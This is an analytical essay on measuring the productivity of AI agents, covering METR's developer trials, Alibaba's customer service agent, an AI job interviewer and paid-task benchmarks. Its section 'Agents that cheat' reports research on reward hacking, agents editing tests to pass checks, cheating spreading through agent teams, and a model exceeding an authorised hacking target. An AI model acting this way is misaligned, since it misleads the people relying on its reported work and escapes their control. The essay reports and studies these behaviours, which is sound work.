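Only the laboratory result and the overall average are clearly above zero. In a typical laboratory study, programmers had to build a very simple web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub's Copilot took 56 per cent less time. Most paid programming involves changing a large system that other people also depend on, and the little evidence from such work is much less favourable.

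The effects also vary widely around the average. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the variation that Maier and colleagues estimate, AI would reduce productivity in roughly a quarter of settings. A company can't tell from the average whether AI would reduce its own productivity. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), another review of coding assistants, likewise finds the studies hard to compare.

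Maier and colleagues found that the average stayed about the same as they added newer studies, and suggested that better AI models may not drive productivity. That conclusion seems premature, because a running average responds slowly to new results and the studies they included end in 2025, when few programmers had started handing whole projects to agents.

### How METR lost its control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools had changed the result. The trial included 57 developers and over 800 tasks, and METR again randomized when the developers could use AI. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

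| Trial | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The newer figures point to a saving, but both ranges include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back certain tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

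A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. With AI, seven take 3.8 hours each and three take one hour each, so the total falls from 40 hours to 29.6, a saving of 26 per cent. If the developer withholds those last three tasks, the trial measures only a fall from 28 hours to 26.6, or 5 per cent. Losing the developers who benefit most from AI also lowers the measured saving.

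The lower pay probably made this worse. A developer might accept a slow day without AI for $150 an hour but refuse it for $50, and those whom AI helps most would refuse first. The two trials are also harder to compare because METR changed the pay and recruited from a wider range of projects at the same time as the tools improved. Even the ten returning developers may be those from the original group who least mind working without AI.

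Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the long ones, the finished tasks make work without AI look faster than it was, and the trial again understates the time saved.

Running several agents at once also makes it hard to measure how long a task takes. A developer might start an agent on one task and spend the next hour on another. Recording that hour against both tasks makes AI look slower than it is. Recording only the minutes spent instructing the agent could make AI look faster than it is, if switching between tasks slows down the other one. Developers told METR they found it hard to know what to record, so the error could go either way. A trial that compares single tasks can also miss the main benefit of agents, which may be that one person can get several tasks done at once.

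Changes in the work can exaggerate the measured benefit of AI. Developers said they now chose different tasks, ones that suited AI, and that quality sometimes differed between the two conditions. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day. If AI halves the time for code, the same work takes six hours, a productivity gain of 33 per cent. If the engineer instead fills the day with four documents and eight pieces of code, that work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50 per cent. The true gain in value normally lies between the two, because the extra code is worth something but wasn't worth writing when it took longer. A trial that uses only the tasks people choose now that they have AI would tend towards the higher figure.

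METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that its estimates are more likely too low than too high. That direction of error is convincing because refusals and withheld tasks both hide savings, though how much they hide is unknown. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a saving of 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5 per cent on the rest. TFD then roughly estimated a saving of 20 per cent by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI would have helped them about as much as the best cases in the data. The 20 per cent figure is a guess about data nobody collected, based on assumptions that TFD deliberately chose to favour AI.

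### Replacing the lost comparison

METR has proposed six ways to continue. The most promising is a shorter, more intensive trial with better pay, because the pay would give developers a reason to accept some work without AI. But by Lijo's estimate, detecting a 10 per cent effect would take about 1,350 tasks. At two hours each and $150 an hour, the developers' pay alone would come to roughly $400,000. A short trial would also miss effects that take months to appear, such as changes in how a team divides its work.

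METR could instead set the tasks itself, so that developers couldn't hold any back. This would bring the trial closer to the laboratory studies, which have produced the largest gains and seem the least like ordinary work. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers could then no longer avoid particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and METR would compare a few dozen people instead of hundreds of tasks.

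The remaining proposals do not use a randomised control group. Tests of agents working alone can show what AI is able to do, but not how much faster it makes a person. METR has since run the survey of technical workers described earlier and studied records of real work. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its staff used the coding agent Claude Code, and used another AI model to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. The estimates implied that staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on those tasks.

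METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit. The model's time estimates were usually longer than people's, and the sessions leave out work that staff did without Claude Code. In a sample of eight pieces of work by one employee, about half would not have existed without AI. Like a consultant's model, the analysis estimates what would have happened without AI instead of measuring it, but its assumptions are easier to inspect.

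Other work from METR since then has also relied on models or company data. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used the growth in code at Anthropic to argue that coding agents had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. Others at METR dispute this conclusion. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, its list of shorter research updates, listed no new trials with developers.

A company about to introduce a tool is in a better position than METR to run an experiment, because its employees haven't yet learned to depend on the tool. It can assign the first licences by lottery and compare the employees who receive them with those still waiting. The opportunity may not last long. Alibaba gave its assistant to all its support employees on 20 February 2024, the day after its trial ended.

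## Experiments in which an agent does the work

Three months after giving its support staff an AI assistant, Alibaba had built an agent that could answer customers itself. In August 2024 it tested the agent on Taobao, its main shopping site, by having randomly chosen workers hand some of their chats to it. Few companies have published experiments like this, in which an agent does a task and a comparison group of people does the same task without it. These experiments are the most direct test of Taylor's claim that agents make productivity measurable.

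### Alibaba's customer service agent

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. For the first two weeks of August, everyone worked without the agent. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised it, while the other 345 kept handling every chat themselves. Wang and colleagues compared how much each group's results changed between the two periods.

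The agent handled only standard enquiries, often about payments. It looked up the customer's order, asked questions and followed the same written procedures as the staff. Two monitoring programs passed a chat to the supervising worker if the customer seemed frustrated or wanted something the agent couldn't provide, and the worker could step in at any time. Alibaba labelled chats as eligible or ineligible for the agent in both groups, so Wang and colleagues could compare eligible chats with and without the agent.

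| Change with the agent | Eligible chats | Ineligible chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all chats | 5.8% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Duration | −15.5% | −1.8% | −3.1% |
| Repeat contacts within seven days (percentage points) | +2.3 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Customer rating (points out of five) | −0.41 | +0.09 | +0.06 |

Neither the changes in repeat contacts nor the change in the rating of all chats is clearly different from zero. For the duration of eligible chats, the table converts a logarithmic estimate to a percentage. Wang and colleagues read that estimate directly as a percentage, so they report a slightly larger fall, 16.8 per cent.

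### Three outcomes, three verdicts

The agent shortened chats by 15.5 per cent, which takes more than a minute off a chat of average length (7 minutes 42 seconds). It made no clear difference to repeat contacts. It lowered customer ratings by 0.41, ten times the size of the gain that Alibaba's assistant had produced earlier that year. A manager's decision to expand or withdraw the agent could therefore depend on whether they looked only at duration or only at ratings.

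Repeat contacts seem to be the measure closest to the task outcome, since a customer whose problem is solved has no reason to write again, but they are an imperfect one. Customers contacted Taobao again about the same issue after 43 per cent of all chats. Some of them may only have been asking about a refund that was on its way, while others with unsolved problems may have given up. The estimate of the agent's effect on repeat contacts is also imprecise, ranging from a small fall to a rise of about five percentage points, or one more returning customer for every 20 eligible chats. When Wang and colleagues analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and clearly above zero. The agent may therefore have left more problems unsolved than the main result suggests.

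Customers rated only 17 per cent of chats. Angry customers may be more likely to leave a rating, in which case the average gives them too much weight. The share of chats with a rating stayed similar in the two groups of workers, but eligible chats were too small a part of the total for this to rule out bias.

The agent finished only 35 per cent of its chats alone. Workers took over another 44 per cent because the request was beyond the agent, 9 per cent because the monitoring program had detected frustration, and 12 per cent on their own initiative. Under a contract that pays for cases solved without a human, the vendor would probably charge for the 35 per cent. Those chats took about half as long as similar chats that people handled, and their customers were no more likely to come back, but customers rated them 0.86 points lower. When each group of chats is weighted by its size, about two-thirds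 of the overall fall in ratings came from chats that the agent had apparently completed successfully.

Wang and colleagues attribute these low ratings to how the agent communicated, because repeat contacts did not rise. That is plausible, although customers who expected nothing better from a second attempt wouldn't have come back either.

The paper puts more emphasis on chats in which customers became frustrated. Ratings for these chats were 0.93 points lower than for similar chats without the agent, even after a worker took over, and repeat contacts were 6 points higher. Workers also wrote fewer messages than in other chats they took over. Lauren Lu, one of the paper's authors, concluded in the Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that having a worker step in "may not be effective at all" once customers feel strongly negative.

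Random assignment doesn't remove selection bias from this comparison. Wang and colleagues selected agent chats in which the customer had become frustrated, then matched them with human chats that had started in a similar way. Many customers in the human chats presumably stayed calm. Frustrated customers give low ratings whoever serves them, so part of the gap comes from how the chats were selected. Among the chats that the agent finished alone, selection favours the agent, because workers had already taken over many of the chats that were going wrong. The low ratings for those chats are therefore harder to attribute to selection.

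### What happened to the other chats

Workers who supervised the agent also did better in the chats they handled entirely themselves. Economists call this a spillover, meaning an effect on work that the experiment didn't directly target. The improvement in each chat was small, but there were 16 times as many of these chats as eligible ones.

Suppose the workers receive 1,000 chats of average length. With the agent, the 58 eligible chats take about 70 minutes less in total, and the other 942 take about 130 minutes less. A company that examined only the eligible chats would miss nearly two-thirds of the time saved. It would also see a sharp fall in ratings, although the average rating across all chats was, if anything, slightly higher.

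Taobao's workers usually have about three chats open at once. Wang and colleagues think the agent left workers more attention for the chats it didn't handle, and found that they switched away from those chats less often. But the difference was only six seconds per chat, which seems very little to raise ratings by 0.09 points. Pay may also have affected ratings. Alibaba paid workers for eligible chats by number, but multiplied their pay for ineligible chats by a quality bonus. If the bonus left out eligible chats, as the paper's description suggests, workers had more to gain from pleasing their own customers than from stepping in to help the agent's.

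The same pay rule makes it hard to calculate a return. Alibaba paid the supervising worker for each eligible chat whether or not the agent had done the work, so it saved no wages on those chats during the trial. Shortening a chat doesn't save an equal amount of labour either, because workers handle several at once. Wang and colleagues don't report what the agent cost to run.

Alibaba could detect the spillover because it randomized workers rather than chats. If it had sent a random half of each worker's eligible chats to the agent, the same workers would have handled the other half with whatever attention the agent had freed. Those comparison chats would have improved too, so the experiment would have underestimated the agent's benefit.

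A spillover can also be harmful, since staff left with only the difficult cases may tire or quit. Alibaba's trial was unlikely to detect this, because the agent finished only about 2 per cent of the workload on its own. Klarna's assistant, which the company says handled two-thirds of its chats, could affect staff very differently.

The agent that Alibaba tested is more than two years old, so its low ratings are weak evidence about agents on sale in late 2026. *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a newer comparison of an agent with human service workers, planned for March to October 2026, with hired students playing the customers. The entry gives no results.

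### Job interviews and what happened to the recruits

Some tasks have outcomes that a company can check weeks later without asking anyone's opinion. For example, after a recruiter interviews an applicant, the employer can see whether the applicant starts the job and stays.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI agent that interviews job applicants by voice. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, PSG randomly divided 67,056 eligible applications into three groups. It assigned 40,103 to the agent and 13,557 to human recruiters, and let applicants in the remaining 13,396 choose between the two. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. A human recruiter always reviewed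 the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer.

| Per 1,000 eligible applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Job offers | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

The AI group had 12 per cent more offers, 18 per cent more starts and 17 per cent more people still employed after a month. These figures cover everyone assigned to the agent, including applicants whose interviews ended because they refused to talk to an AI (5 per cent of AI interviews) or because of technical faults (7 per cent). Nearly half of the PSG recruiters surveyed had predicted that fewer of the agent's applicants would stay, and only 13 per cent had predicted that more would.

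The increase in offers is weak evidence on its own, because the recruiters knew which interviews the agent had conducted and might have been more generous to applicants they hadn't met. If they had lowered their standards, more of the extra recruits should have dropped out later. But in both groups, about 82 per cent of those who started were still there after a month. The agent didn't improve retention, but the extra recruits stayed as often as the others. In a revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

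Jabarian and Henkel think the agent collected more useful information. It covered at least ten of the guide's 14 topics in half of its interviews, while human recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. But human recruiters were much more likely to end an interview early because an applicant seemed unsuitable, so the agent may have covered more topics with some applicants simply because it continued the interview.

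Among the applicants who could choose, 78 per cent picked the agent, and they had lower test scores than those who picked a person. If PSG had let everyone choose and then compared the results, the agent would have looked worse because it interviewed weaker applicants. Many companies let customers choose between an agent and a person, and a simple comparison of the two has the same flaw.

The experiment is a good measure of the agent's effect on hiring, but putting a money value on that effect takes more assumptions. PSG had a steady supply of applicants, so it might have filled the same jobs by interviewing more people. In that case, the benefit is that PSG needed about 18 applications instead of 22 for each recruit who stayed a month. The agent also saved recruiters a 10-to-20-minute interview, but they took about twice as long to review its interviews as their own, according to eWeek's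 *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. A month is also a short test in an industry where up to 60 per cent of staff may leave in a year.

Jabarian and Henkel registered their plans before the trial and declared no conflicts of interest while it ran. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG afterwards. The agent is about a year and a half old.

### Debt collection and online sales

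Later outcomes can also show that an agent did worse than its completed tasks suggest. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied telephone calls to borrowers who had missed a payment, partly through a randomised experiment. AI callers were much less successful than human callers at getting borrowers to pay. When human callers took over six days after the missed payment, they closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1 per cent less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later payments. A lender that counted finished calls, or stopped measuring after a few weeks, would have missed part of the loss.

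These AI callers are much older than the other systems here. *Better than Human?*, a February 2024 draft of the same paper, already contained one-year results, so the first calls took place by early 2023. Voice agents have improved a lot since then, so the experiment is more useful as a warning about short measurement periods than as evidence of what an AI caller can do today.

The newest large trial, Tannenbaum's *Selling in the Wild* (2026), measured revenue. It tested a sales agent called Javo on 100 websites between May and September 2026, using a version fixed that April. The websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to no agent, Javo or an agent built on a leading general-purpose model. Some also assigned visitors to human sales staff. On the sites that sell directly, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10 per cent compared with no agent, with a range of about 5 to 15 per cent.

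That figure includes visitors who never opened the chat, so it doesn't depend on guessing which of the agent's customers would have bought something anyway. It also accounts for visitors who left because the chat window annoyed them.

Tannenbaum's comparison with human staff is weaker. Among visitors who sent a message, 11.26 per cent of those with Javo and 11.20 per cent of those with human staff bought something or took a similar step, such as booking a consultation. A conversation with Javo cost 1.8 per cent as much as one with human staff. The websites assigned all visitors at random, but Javo greeted visitors after 25 seconds on product pages, while the human staff used each site's ordinary chat window. Different kinds of shoppers may therefore have started conversations in the two groups.

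Tannenbaum, the paper's only author, works for the company that makes Javo. The result is for revenue, not profit, and some of the extra sales may have come from competitors. A seller could still measure what an agent adds by copying the basic design and hiding the agent from a random fifth of its visitors.

### Perplexity's matched tasks

Most companies have records of an agent's work but no random assignment. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) tried to make a fair comparison from such records in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*. They used data from Perplexity, an AI company that offers both a search assistant and an agent called Computer, which can complete a whole piece of work, such as researching and producing a document. The data cover the first three months after Computer's release in February 2026.

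People tend to give an agent harder tasks than they give a search tool, so comparing all sessions would be misleading. Yang and colleagues found 10,000 cases in which the same person had sent nearly identical opening requests to Computer and Search. Computer worked on these tasks for an average of 26 minutes, and Search for 33 seconds. The researchers concluded that Computer cut the time needed to complete the task from 269 minutes to 36, and the cost by 94 per cent.

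Yang and colleagues estimated the 269 minutes rather than timing them. They listed the actions that Computer had performed, such as those needed to create a file, and estimated how long an experienced person with Search would take to do each one by hand. The 36 minutes match Computer's 26 minutes of work plus ten minutes that they assumed the user would spend supervising it, so the verification time wasn't measured either.

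This method can overstate the time an inefficient agent saves. If Computer takes 40 steps to finish something that a person would do in ten, the estimate includes the human time for all 40. Yang and colleagues found that Computer would still save time on average if people needed only a seventh of the assumed time for each action. Computer is therefore likely to be faster than a person who would actually have done all this work, though the size of the saving is uncertain. Yang, in an article with the same title, calls the estimates "approximate orders of magnitude".

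Matching the opening requests also doesn't establish that the user wanted the same thing both times. Someone might ask Search about competitors' prices out of curiosity, then send the same words to Computer to get a finished spreadsheet. That person might never have made the spreadsheet by hand, as with the dashboard in METR's example, and then the saving would be imaginary. Another user might turn to Computer because Search had just answered poorly, so the matched tasks could be ones that Search handles unusually badly.

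Other results from the study suggest that this matters. In a separate sample, 23 per cent of requests to Computer involved a kind of work the user had never attempted with Search.

Yang and colleagues also report that users were dissatisfied with 1.3 per cent of Computer's responses and 2.9 per cent of Search's. They inferred dissatisfaction from the user's next message, for example if it corrected the answer or repeated the request. A user who accepts a polished but wrong document therefore counts as satisfied, as PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out. Three of the study's four authors work for Perplexity, which supplied all the data, and the study compares only Perplexity products.

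## Tests that give agents complete paid tasks

In the Perplexity study, the researchers had to estimate how long the agent's tasks would have taken people. A test can avoid that estimate by using work that someone has already done for a known price or in a known time. The testers collect the original instructions, files and finished product, then give an agent the same instructions and files, and someone grades what it delivers. No customer depends on the result, so the testers can give the same job to a dozen agents.

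### Three tests and their graders

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of the same name, which covers mostly office work. The test has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, drawing on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a possible client. To grade the AI's work, an expert in the same occupation compares it with a professional's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

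The comparison isn't perfectly blind, because some models have a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts judging quality gave the same verdict only 71 per cent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the prices in GDPval, which average $391 a task, by multiplying the hours each task takes by the median wage in the occupation, so they aren't amounts that anyone paid.

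*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, instead uses 240 real freelance projects, including animated advertisements, floor plans and jewellery designs. The researchers collected most of them by paying freelancers on the website Upwork for samples of past work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to the people who did the work, and together the projects were worth $143,991. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the majority decides.

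This standard is closer to a real sale than an expert's preference would be, but the client is imaginary. Evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each decision and had none of their own money at stake. They agreed with one another 94 per cent of the time, but this is limited evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every deliverable failed in the first round and evaluators who rejected everything would have agreed perfectly.

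Software does most of the grading in SWE-Lancer, another OpenAI test. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it contains over 1,400 software tasks from Upwork, for which clients paid more than $1 million in total and up to $32,000 for a single task. For coding tasks, automated tests run the finished program from end to end. For management tasks, the model chooses between technical proposals and passes if it picks the same one as the original manager, which it can do by luck.

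| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | SWE-Lancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which people grade 220 | 240 | Over 1,400 |
| Source of the price | Hours × median wage | Fee reported by the freelancer | Payment on Upwork |
| What counts as a pass | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | Evaluators think a client would accept it | The code passes the tests, or the model picks the manager's choice |
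| Launch score | 47.6% | 2.5% | 26.2% of coding jobs, 44.9% of management tasks |
| Best later score | 84.9% | 15.8% | – |

### Scores in 2026

GPT-5.5 has taken both of the tests that people grade. It matched or beat the professional on 84.9 per cent of GDPval tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, but completed only 6.3 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Neither figure is the share of human work that GPT-5.5 can do. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which suit language models, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects mostly call for images, video, sound or 3D models and took people much longer.

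The best published score on the Remote Labor Index is 15.8 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the top score had more than quadrupled in under eight months. Some of that increase comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its drafts. Better conditions don't explain the whole increase, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 per cent after the testers had already extended the time limit and installed more software. Anthropic has released stronger models since Fable 5, so 15.8 per cent is probably out of date.

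The share of projects completed can also differ from the share of money earned. At launch the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of the projects but earned 1.2 per cent of their total value ($1,720), because it succeeded mainly on cheap ones.

OpenAI has largely stopped publishing comparisons with professionals. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead gives results from GDPval-AA, an outside version of the test in which an AI judge compares different models' work. The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Claude Opus 5 has a rating of 1,861, against 1,494 for GPT-5.5. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the judge would prefer Opus 5's work about nine times in ten. A buyer can tell from the ratings which model is better, but not how often either model's work would be acceptable.

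The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* omit GDPval and SWE-Lancer but include newer tests, such as Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional workflows in 55 fields. Astra scored 59.3 per cent on that test. SWE-Lancer's launch scores are only of historical interest because they come from a model that is now several generations old.

### The cost of an accepted task

A pass rate becomes useful to a buyer once it is combined with the cost of attempts and checking. In GDPval, the average task that people graded would take a professional 404 minutes, worth $361 in wages. GPT-5 did it in under five minutes for about 76 cents, which makes it 474 times cheaper. But experts took 109 minutes, worth $86, to judge its work, and only 39 per cent was good enough. If an expert checks every attempt and does the failed tasks by hand, the expected cost of a task is:

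**$0.76 + $86 + (0.61 × $361) = $307**

The saving is 15 per cent. With the older GPT-4o, which passed 12.5 per cent of the time, the same procedure cost 11 per cent more than having people do everything.

Putting GPT-5.5's pass rate of 84.9 per cent into the formula and leaving the other figures unchanged lowers the cost to about $141 a task. Eliminating every remaining failure would save another $54, leaving $87, nearly all of it for checking. Halving checking time instead would save $43.

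The calculation may underestimate the benefit of using the AI. A manager who set the task could probably check the result in less than 109 minutes, and the formula leaves out the checking that companies also do on people's work. Patwardhan and colleagues also had experts re-examine work by GPT-5 that had lost its comparison. The experts most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

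On the other hand, about 3 per cent of the verdicts on that losing work were "catastrophic", for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. That is a little under 2 per cent of all GPT-5's work. If reviewers missed all of these cases and each cost the company $3,000, the saving of $54 a task would disappear.

A company can make a similar calculation for its own work:

**Cost per accepted task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ share accepted**

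The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra cost $7.09 per coding task at its highest effort setting. Suppose a company gives an agent 100 programming tasks at that price and has an engineer, who costs $60 an hour, check the results. The engineer takes 20 minutes to check each attempt and would take 90 minutes to do each task alone. The attempts cost $709 and the checking costs $2,000, regardless of how many attempts succeed. The engineer then does the rejected tasks by hand.

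| Share accepted | Cost per accepted task | Total for all 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $30 | $3,609 |
| 60% | $45 | $6,309 |
| 30% | $90 | $9,009 |
| 20% | $135 | $9,909 |
| No agent | – | $9,000 |

The agent breaks even at a pass rate of about 30 per cent, although each attempt costs only a twelfth as much as the engineer. At a pass rate of 60 per cent, a vendor that divided its fees by the number of accepted tasks and ignored checking would report $12 per task instead of $45.

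The company could also send rejected tasks back to the agent. This is worth the money if the next attempt is likely to succeed, perhaps because the engineer has explained what was wrong. If the agent fails the same tasks every time, each retry wastes another $27.

Freelance projects are a harder case. The testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each one. If it had always spent the full amount, its attempts would have cost $949 per accepted project, while the average project is worth about $600. Most attempts cost less than the limit, so the true figure is lower, but neither figure includes the cost of checking the work. The Remote Labor Index measures savings with "autoflation", which counts the AI's cost where it succeeds and the freelancer's fee where it fails. This leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of identifying them, so it would overstate what a client could save.

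A client could pay for fewer failures by using agents only for sound editing, logos and interactive charts, which they did comparatively well from the start. Project length is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the index did not fall as projects got longer, whereas in GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours.

### Code that passes its tests

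The engineer in the example checks every attempt by hand. Automated tests are much cheaper, but they may accept work that a person would reject. METR has twice compared automated tests with human review in programming.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the human-written tests on 38 per cent of them. None of the code was ready to merge into the project, because of problems such as untidy code and missing tests or documentation. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to repair code that had passed, about a third of the time needed to do the whole task.

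METR's larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark made from real faults in open-source software. Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, reviewed code that had passed the benchmark's tests and would have rejected roughly half of it. METR adjusted this figure for inconsistency among the maintainers, who also rejected some human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

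The agents in that comparison date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments. Developers of newer models are aware of the problem. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on the FrontierCode benchmark, it told the model that the goal was "clean, mergeable code".

The cost of this gap depends on what the company does with the flawed code. Suppose the code passes the tests in 60 of the example's 100 tasks, but half of those 60 are not mergeable. If the engineer redoes these 30 from scratch, the total rises from $6,309 to $9,009 and the saving is gone. If the engineer repairs them in 25 minutes each, the total is $7,059 and the company still saves 22 per cent. If nobody checks beyond the tests, the company will record a saving of 30 per cent and pay for the flaws later.

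### Unreliable checkers

Many companies now use an AI model to check an agent's work. The Center for AI Safety tried this for the Remote Labor Index, adjusting an AI judge until it passed about as much of older models' work as human evaluators did. When it was then tried on newer models, the judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human evaluators did, and 18.8 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

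One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, misshapen 3D model that didn't match it. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the file in 3D software and inspect it, and AI models are still not very good at using such software. So a company that tests its checker on last year's agent can't assume it will work on this year's, whose mistakes may be more convincing.

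Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, measured both kinds of error on simulated airline customer service. They compared an AI judge with a program that checked whether the booking database ended in the right state. The judge passed 10 per cent of the failed tasks and rejected 21 per cent of the successful ones. At those rates, if an agent completes 600 of 1,000 tasks properly, the judge approves 514 tasks, including 40 failures. It also rejects 126 successful tasks, which someone may then redo. The rates are rough because Wang and Qi had only 80 conversations and the errors came from three tasks.

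Wang and Qi also found a judge on their own company's platform that ignored part of its instructions. It was supposed to lower its score when a few examples dominated a set of training data, but it gave 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were. Nobody had noticed because the judge always returned a number. Wang and Qi suggest a simple test: remove the quality that the checker is meant to measure and see whether the score changes.

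### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a check without doing the work, for instance by editing the tests its code has to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. Economists expect this kind of distortion whenever credit depends on a measure that is easier to improve than the work it is meant to reflect.

Agents that rarely cheat alone may cheat in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

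These results make it risky to estimate a team's failure rate by testing one agent at a time. A company might find that a single agent cheats on 2 per cent of tasks, decide that is tolerable and stop checking. If one cheat then goes unnoticed and other agents copy it, the number of completed tasks will look the same or better while fewer are completed properly. Cheats also tend to cluster within teams, so a company that samples finished tasks should take them from many teams.

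Models differ a lot in how they behave alone. OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task and tested whether they would go beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time when run without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test doesn't show how Astra behaves among teammates that cheat.

### Machine-checked proof

The strongest check available for software is a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. A programmer, or an AI model, states exactly what the software must do and writes a proof that it always does. A separate program then checks that every step follows from the ones before. This check doesn't depend on how convincing the proof sounds, so it can't repeat the AI judge's mistake about the bathroom. The proof also covers every case in its statement, not just the ones someone thought to try, as in ordinary tests.

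Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that in a project with its partner Theorem, Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Anthropic sells Claude, but this evidence requires less trust in the vendor than most, because a computer can check the proofs.

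Valuing the project at 123 times 20 person-years would still be wrong, because the new proofs cover narrower properties than the seL4 proof, which shows that a whole operating-system core does what its specification requires. One of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips can't crash with a memory error. It applies to programs that do one thing at a time, with inputs up to a set size.

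A proof doesn't establish that the software is useful. A payroll program could be proven free of memory errors and still pay everyone nothing. Checking the proof takes almost no effort, but a person still has to decide which properties matter and check that the formal statement expresses them. An agent that writes its own statement could choose one that is easy to prove.

The value of a proof also depends on what would have happened without it. If Claude fixes a bug that attackers would have found, the benefit could be very large. If nobody would have found the bug, or nobody uses the library, the benefit is close to zero, even though the proof is just as valid. Most business tasks can't be checked this way, because nobody can specify exactly what makes a presentation persuasive or a customer satisfied.

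### What whole-task tests leave out

Testers have to write down everything the agent needs to know, which is often a large part of the job. Experts judged 89 per cent of GDPval's tasks to be well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find certain data, GPT-5 did worse. In the programming example, if the agent needs 30 minutes more briefing than an engineer, the cost of an accepted task rises from $45 to $95, which is more than the engineer costs.

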